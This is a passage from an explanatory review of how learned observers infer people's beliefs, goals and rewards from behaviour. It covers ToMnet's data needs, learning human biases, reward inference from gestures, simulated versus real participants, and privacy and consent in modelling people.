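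The observer also needs to be compared with an equally flexible network that uses no mental states and predicts visits directly from the location records, the date, the weather and the message. Cuzzolin cites evidence that programs may be able to pass current theory-of-mind tests without simulating minds, so a good score here would mean little on its own. For a fair comparison, both programs first train on the same data from earlier holidays, when the researchers sent random messages about other shops. If the network is just as good at predicting which customers will respond, the inferred beliefs have not improved the predictions.

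A harder test could use a second holiday, when the bakery closes at noon and the message says so. An observer that represents beliefs about opening hours should predict more visits in the morning and fewer in the afternoon, even if no earlier message mentioned early closing. An observer that has learned only that messages from shops attract customers will predict more visits all day.

Before any message goes out, the researchers should also ask a random quarter of the customers how likely they think it is that the bakery is open. They would need to analyse these customers separately, because the question might prompt some of them to look up the hours. The answers would be a direct but noisy check on the observer's second number.

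Each customer either receives the opening-hours message or doesn't, so the experiment can test the observer's predictions only for groups. It could show that the customers the observer identified as expecting a closed bakery behaved that way on average, but it could not confirm what any one of them believed. If the rival had trained on enough messages of every kind, including ones about early closing, it might match the observer on both holidays. Then only the customers' own answers, of all the evidence in the experiment, could favour one program over the other.

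## Why artificial agents supply the training data, and what learning from people requires

A learned observer needs a lot of behaviour to train on and labels to check its answers against. Programs can easily produce that behaviour in worlds whose rules the researcher wrote, and their mistakes don't hurt anyone.

Bianco and Ognibene (2022), in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, generated their training data on maps of 11 by 11 cells. Each walk began with an agent, a target and three identical distractors in random places. The agent could see only the 5 by 5 cells around it, and its planner tracked the probability that each cell held the target, so every walk included belief labels. Thirty walks on each of 300 maps gave 9,000 examples.

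A simplified version of ToMnet was trained to predict which of the four objects the agent was looking for. Its accuracy was about 60% after 150 walks, 69% after 750 and 72% after 9,000, so the last twelvefold increase in data added only three points. An observer also trained to predict labelled beliefs did as well with 750 walks as one without that task did with 1,800.

Nobody can observe a person's beliefs directly, so Bianco and Ognibene propose that a robot should train on its own beliefs and behaviour, as MetaMind's agents do. The robot would share those agents' limit and could misjudge a person who forgets where the target was.

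Open recordings of people are scarcer. *Directions for computational theory of mind* (Kumar, Zaroukian and colleagues) describes one collection of 900 hours of video from cars in five American cities, with labels for whether each pedestrian was crossing the street. The labels don't record whether the pedestrian had noticed the car. Kumar and colleagues recommend collecting recordings of people playing games and generating behaviour with trained agents, whose parameters and policies the researcher knows.

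Simulation is also safer. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had people compare possible movements of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The researchers showed the movements in simulation because some would have been dangerous near a person. With a safety filter, people would have seen only acceptable movements. The researchers cite evidence that a program trained on such data gives too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

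### Thirty-two million examples

Jara-Ettinger objects that ToMnet needed 32 million training examples to infer goals as well as a six-month-old infant does. An infant who learned the same way would need almost 175,000 labelled examples every day from birth, or about five per second if awake ten hours a day.

The total comes from 2 million training steps with 16 examples each. Fewer might have been enough, since Rabinowitz and colleagues picked sensible-looking settings without trying to optimise them, and their experiment with random agents used only 640,000 examples. ToMnet also didn't need anyone to label the agents' goals, because it learned by predicting what each agent did next. An infant who watches a parent reach for a cup gets similar feedback a moment later.

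ToMnet also needs the heavy training only once, and can then interpret a new agent from a handful of episodes. Jara-Ettinger expected meta-learning to reduce the need for data in this way.

Collecting a large training set is practical with simulated agents, because another million episodes take only computer time. With people, someone still has to supply the original training data. If each of the 32 million examples used five one-minute episodes from a volunteer, and no episode appeared twice, the recordings would last about 300 years. Paying the volunteers $15 an hour would cost $40 million.

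Reusing episodes in different combinations would greatly reduce the amount of data needed, and some companies already have enough data on people's behaviour. But a meta-learned observer needs several episodes identified as coming from the same person, and Google's recorded trips, for example, were anonymous.

### Learning how people go wrong

Observers of people also have to allow for people's systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, but the outcome would also fit a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

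Shah and colleagues tried to learn such errors from data. They trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's planning, so it could predict the demonstrator's actions from a map and a set of rewards. To infer unknown rewards, they adjusted the rewards until the network predicted the observed actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot infer both a demonstrator's rewards and how it plans from behavior without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tried two. In one version, the observer knew the demonstrator's rewards on 7,000 of 8,000 maps. In the other, it knew none of the rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to rational. Its planning network therefore started as a near-perfect planner, and the observer then adjusted the network and its reward estimates together.

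The demonstrators were all simulated. One planned perfectly, two discounted the future in ways that made nearby rewards tempting, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. Each also had a version that chose its actions through softmax and so made random errors. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards, averaged separately over the six demonstrators with random errors and the six without.

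| How the observer modelled the demonstrator | No random errors | Random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices, neural planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumed softmax choice, neural planner | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned the errors from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned errors and rewards together | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Assumed perfect choices, exact planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

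Learning the demonstrators' errors gave the best average results, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit was small compared with the performance lost by using an approximate neural planner. An exact planner did better with all six demonstrators who made no random errors, even though it assumed they were unbiased and five of them were biased. It did badly with demonstrators who made random errors. The comparison doesn't include an exact planner that allowed for random errors, which might have done well with both groups.

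When the observer learned errors and rewards together without starting from a near-perfect planner, its score fell to 3%. So even 8,000 demonstrations were not enough to separate rewards from errors without a helpful assumption. Each demonstration also specified what the agent would do from every cell, whereas a person's walk shows only one route. The method also assumed that a demonstrator makes the same errors on every map, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

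Schwarzer and colleagues removed the planner. Their method, Supervised Reward Inference, learns to convert behaviour directly into rewards:

Choose f and g to make the average of (g(s, f(B)) − r(s))² as small as possible.

B is a set of recorded movements from one task, and r(s) is the true reward in state s. The network f compresses the movements into a short list of numbers, and the network g uses that list to predict the reward in any state. After training on many tasks with known rewards, the program can infer the reward for a new task from the movements alone. On Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, it scored close to the maximum with every kind of demonstrator.

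Movements can reveal a goal even when they aren't attempts at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking it up. A program trained on the reward inferred from this gesture moved the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Programs that imitated the gesture made no progress.

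This took 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. Reaching for a point was easier and needed less data. With 80 tasks and 1,000 labelled states in each, the program covered 79% of the distance, even though its demonstrators had circled around the wrong place.

Schwarzer and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and a suitable network, the method's inferences are as accurate as the behaviour allows, provided that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. If everyone in the training data reaches 10 centimetres to the left of what they want, the program will learn to infer a target 10 centimetres to the right of each reach. It will then infer the wrong target for a newcomer who reaches accurately.

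In these experiments, scripts produced the behaviour and the simulator supplied the rewards. Researchers could collect human behaviour with known rewards by giving people tasks, such as putting a cup on a shelf. But people may make different mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

### When the model of the person is wrong

A small error in the model of a person can greatly distort the inferred reward if what the person wants has little effect on what they do. Suppose people walk 30 + θ/10 centimetres from a wall, where θ measures how much they dislike being near it. If an observer uses 31 instead of 30, predictions of where a person with a known θ will walk are off by only one centimetre, but the θ inferred from where a person walks is off by 10. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues that when actions vary continuously, even arbitrarily small errors in the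 model can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

If the model of the person is right, however, the person's mistakes can be informative. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a hole who could go for either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the choice reveals nothing about which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to go for the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism learns the preference, but one who assumes the person is rational may conclude that the reward is worth a great deal of danger.

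The harm from a wrong model also depends on how a program uses the model's predictions. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) studied this in simulated traffic. Trucks blocked two of three lanes ahead of a robot car, which had to move into the left lane either in front of or behind a simulated human driver. One model of the driver assumed that the driver had goals, such as avoiding collisions and making progress, and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much each mattered. The other was a black-box neural network that predicted the driver's actions directly.

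Both models first trained on recordings of the driver alone on the road. The goal-based model predicted that the driver would make room to avoid a collision, so the robot moved in front. The black-box model had no examples of the driver reacting to another car, so the robot waited and went behind.

More data didn't help the black-box model at first. In one set of recordings, the robot drove at a constant speed and had little effect on the driver. When the robot collected its own data, it kept waiting, so the data never showed what the driver would do if the robot moved in front. The black-box model matched the goal-based model only when trained on recordings of a robot that already drove optimally, and it needed about ten times as much data.

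Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways that contradicted the goal-based model, such as giving it blind spots or having it plan only one step ahead. The goal-based model still earned the robot more reward when data were scarce. The black-box model caught up in most cases but did not overtake it.

This was partly luck. One of the changed drivers wanted to stay ahead of robot cars. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the robot moved in front. An accurate prediction would have led the robot's short-sighted planner to wait, which would have earned less reward in the long run. On a real road, the same error could cause a crash. Swamy and colleagues expect that black-box models will usually do better if they have enough of the right data.

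### A live test with a robot's questions

Merker and colleagues tested their method with 12 people. They started from the problem that people teaching a robot can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug gets to another person.

Their program keeps what it learned about the features that the person taught well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better. The model of the person's answer is a form of softmax:

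P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗwₗ(Aₗ − Bₗ)))

Aₗ and Bₗ are the amounts of feature l in the two movements, wₗ is how much the person cares about it, and βₗ is how much attention they pay to it. Suppose movement A keeps the mug one unit further from a bystander but two units closer to the laptop, and the weights are 2 for the bystander and 1 for the laptop. Someone who attends fully to both (β of 1) is equally likely to choose either movement. Someone who attends only to the bystander chooses movement A 88% of the time. The program can therefore learn more about a neglected feature by telling people to focus on it.

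The researchers told participants that the robot should keep the mug upright, near the table, and away from the laptop and the bystander. Participants then answered ten questions for each of two tasks, under four versions of the program. The program inferred better rewards when it had corrected its starting assumptions (p < 0.001) and when it explained what to focus on (p < 0.001), and each made the other more effective.

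Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, although people did not significantly prefer the versions with them. One participant liked balancing the features without guidance.

The researchers had set the objectives, so they knew the right answer. But the test covered only preferences, and its 12 participants had an average age of 24, so its results can't be used to estimate how often the method would fail with other kinds of users. Merker and colleagues also applied the method to a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen, but the learning took place offline.

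### Simulated people compared with real ones

Merker and colleagues also tested their method on simulated people. The corrected starting assumptions helped in both settings, and in simulation they increased the reward by an average of 11.3% after ten questions. With real people, explanations led to better rewards after ten questions. But when a simulated person had neglected one feature, explanations produced quick gains that later shrank. Without the corrected assumptions, explanations eventually made the results worse.

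A likely reason is that the simulated person paid full attention to every feature unless the program directed it elsewhere, so an explanation could only make its answers less complete. Real people may have needed the explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because the benefit for real people might also have faded with more questions.

Researchers can instead train simulated people on recordings, an approach that had mixed results in Overcooked. Language models are more flexible because they can imitate shoppers or patients without a script for each one. But in the 2026 shopping study, a language model usually failed to predict a real shopper's exact next action.

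A simulated shopper needs to make the same kinds of choices about as often as real shoppers do, but it doesn't have to match every click, because a real shopper might not make the same clicks twice. Researchers could check this by measuring how often each group compares prices or gives up. They could then train one observer on simulated shoppers and another on real ones, and test both on real shoppers who weren't in either training set.

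A language model can also be assigned a belief, for instance that an item is out of stock, which provides a label for every session. But the observer may learn the model's stereotypes, such as that careful shoppers are always anxious introverts. An observer trained and tested on these simulated shoppers could score very well without accurately inferring the goals and beliefs of real ones.

### What the observer can't see

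Rabinowitz and colleagues left observers with a limited view of the scene for later work. A camera outside a shop can't read a notice inside the door. If a customer reads it and leaves, the observer has to infer what the notice said as well as what the customer wanted:

P(x, b, R | actions) ∝ P(actions | b, R) × P(b | x) × P(x) × P(R)

Here x is the hidden part of the world, b is the customer's belief and R is the reward. P(b | x) is the probability that someone who could see x would form belief b. This term lets the observer learn about the shop from the customer, as people did in the experiment with hidden food carts.

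Watching several people helps because they have different preferences but see the same notice. Suppose the observer starts with a 0.1 probability that the shop is closed, and that a fifth of customers leave at the door even when the shop is open. If one customer leaves, the probability that the shop is closed rises to 0.36. If three in a row leave independently, it rises to 0.93.

### New people and changing goals

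Observers trained on one group may misread another. When Swamy and colleagues trained both driver models on the original driver and tested them on the changed ones, the goal-based model generally transferred better. The changed drivers mostly still wanted to avoid collisions, so part of the goal-based model still applied.

People also differ in how they infer one another's beliefs and goals. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* describes a task in which children watched an actor who had a false belief about where a toy was. Autistic children aged six to eight did not anticipate where the actor would look, while typically developing children did at 25 months. Theory of mind can also change with age and after a stroke. An observer predicting how one person will respond to another's mistake therefore needs to allow for people who don't notice the mistake.

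Even one person changes over time. ToMnet ignores the order of past episodes, so someone who ate Korean food for five days and then Mexican food for five looks the same as someone who alternated between the two. This is harmless when an agent's tastes are fixed, as they were in the simulations, but it would hide a change of taste.

An observer could give old episodes less weight. If an episode's weight falls by 10% with each new visit, the new taste accounts for more than half of the total weight seven visits after a change. Faster forgetting would shorten the delay, but the observer would then rely on fewer visits and could mistake a whim for a new preference.

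### People who respond to being modelled

Helping someone can change the behaviour that the observer learned from. If a robot starts bringing a student lunch, the student stops walking to the food trucks, and the robot no longer sees which one the student would have chosen. If it always brings Mexican food, it may never learn that the student has grown tired of it. The robot car that always waited had the same problem. An assistant can occasionally offer something different, but then the person sometimes gets a worse lunch.

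People may also act differently because they know a program is predicting them. A driver who learns that robot cars always give way may start cutting in front of them. Recordings made before these cars arrived would not contain this behaviour, so the observer would need to keep learning after release, and its designers would need to retest it as people adapted.

### Privacy and consent

Researchers can record everything an artificial agent does and believes without invading anyone's privacy. With people, the data that would help most in inferring their beliefs are intrusive: where they went, what they looked at and what they were thinking. The volunteers in the shopping study had agreed to the recording.

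Agreeing to a recording is different from agreeing to every inference a program could draw from it. Someone who shares their location to get better directions may not expect a program to conclude that they have lost interest in their job. A more accurate observer can reveal more of what a person chose not to tell anyone. Consent also affects who is in the data. If people with irregular routines are more likely to refuse, an observer trained on the rest will be least reliable for those who refused.

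An assistant could keep its inferences on the person's device, show them to the person and let the person correct or delete them. A correction such as "I thought the shop was closed" would also supply a belief label, which recordings lack. These labels would be incomplete, since people won't bother to correct every error and may not want to admit some mistakes.
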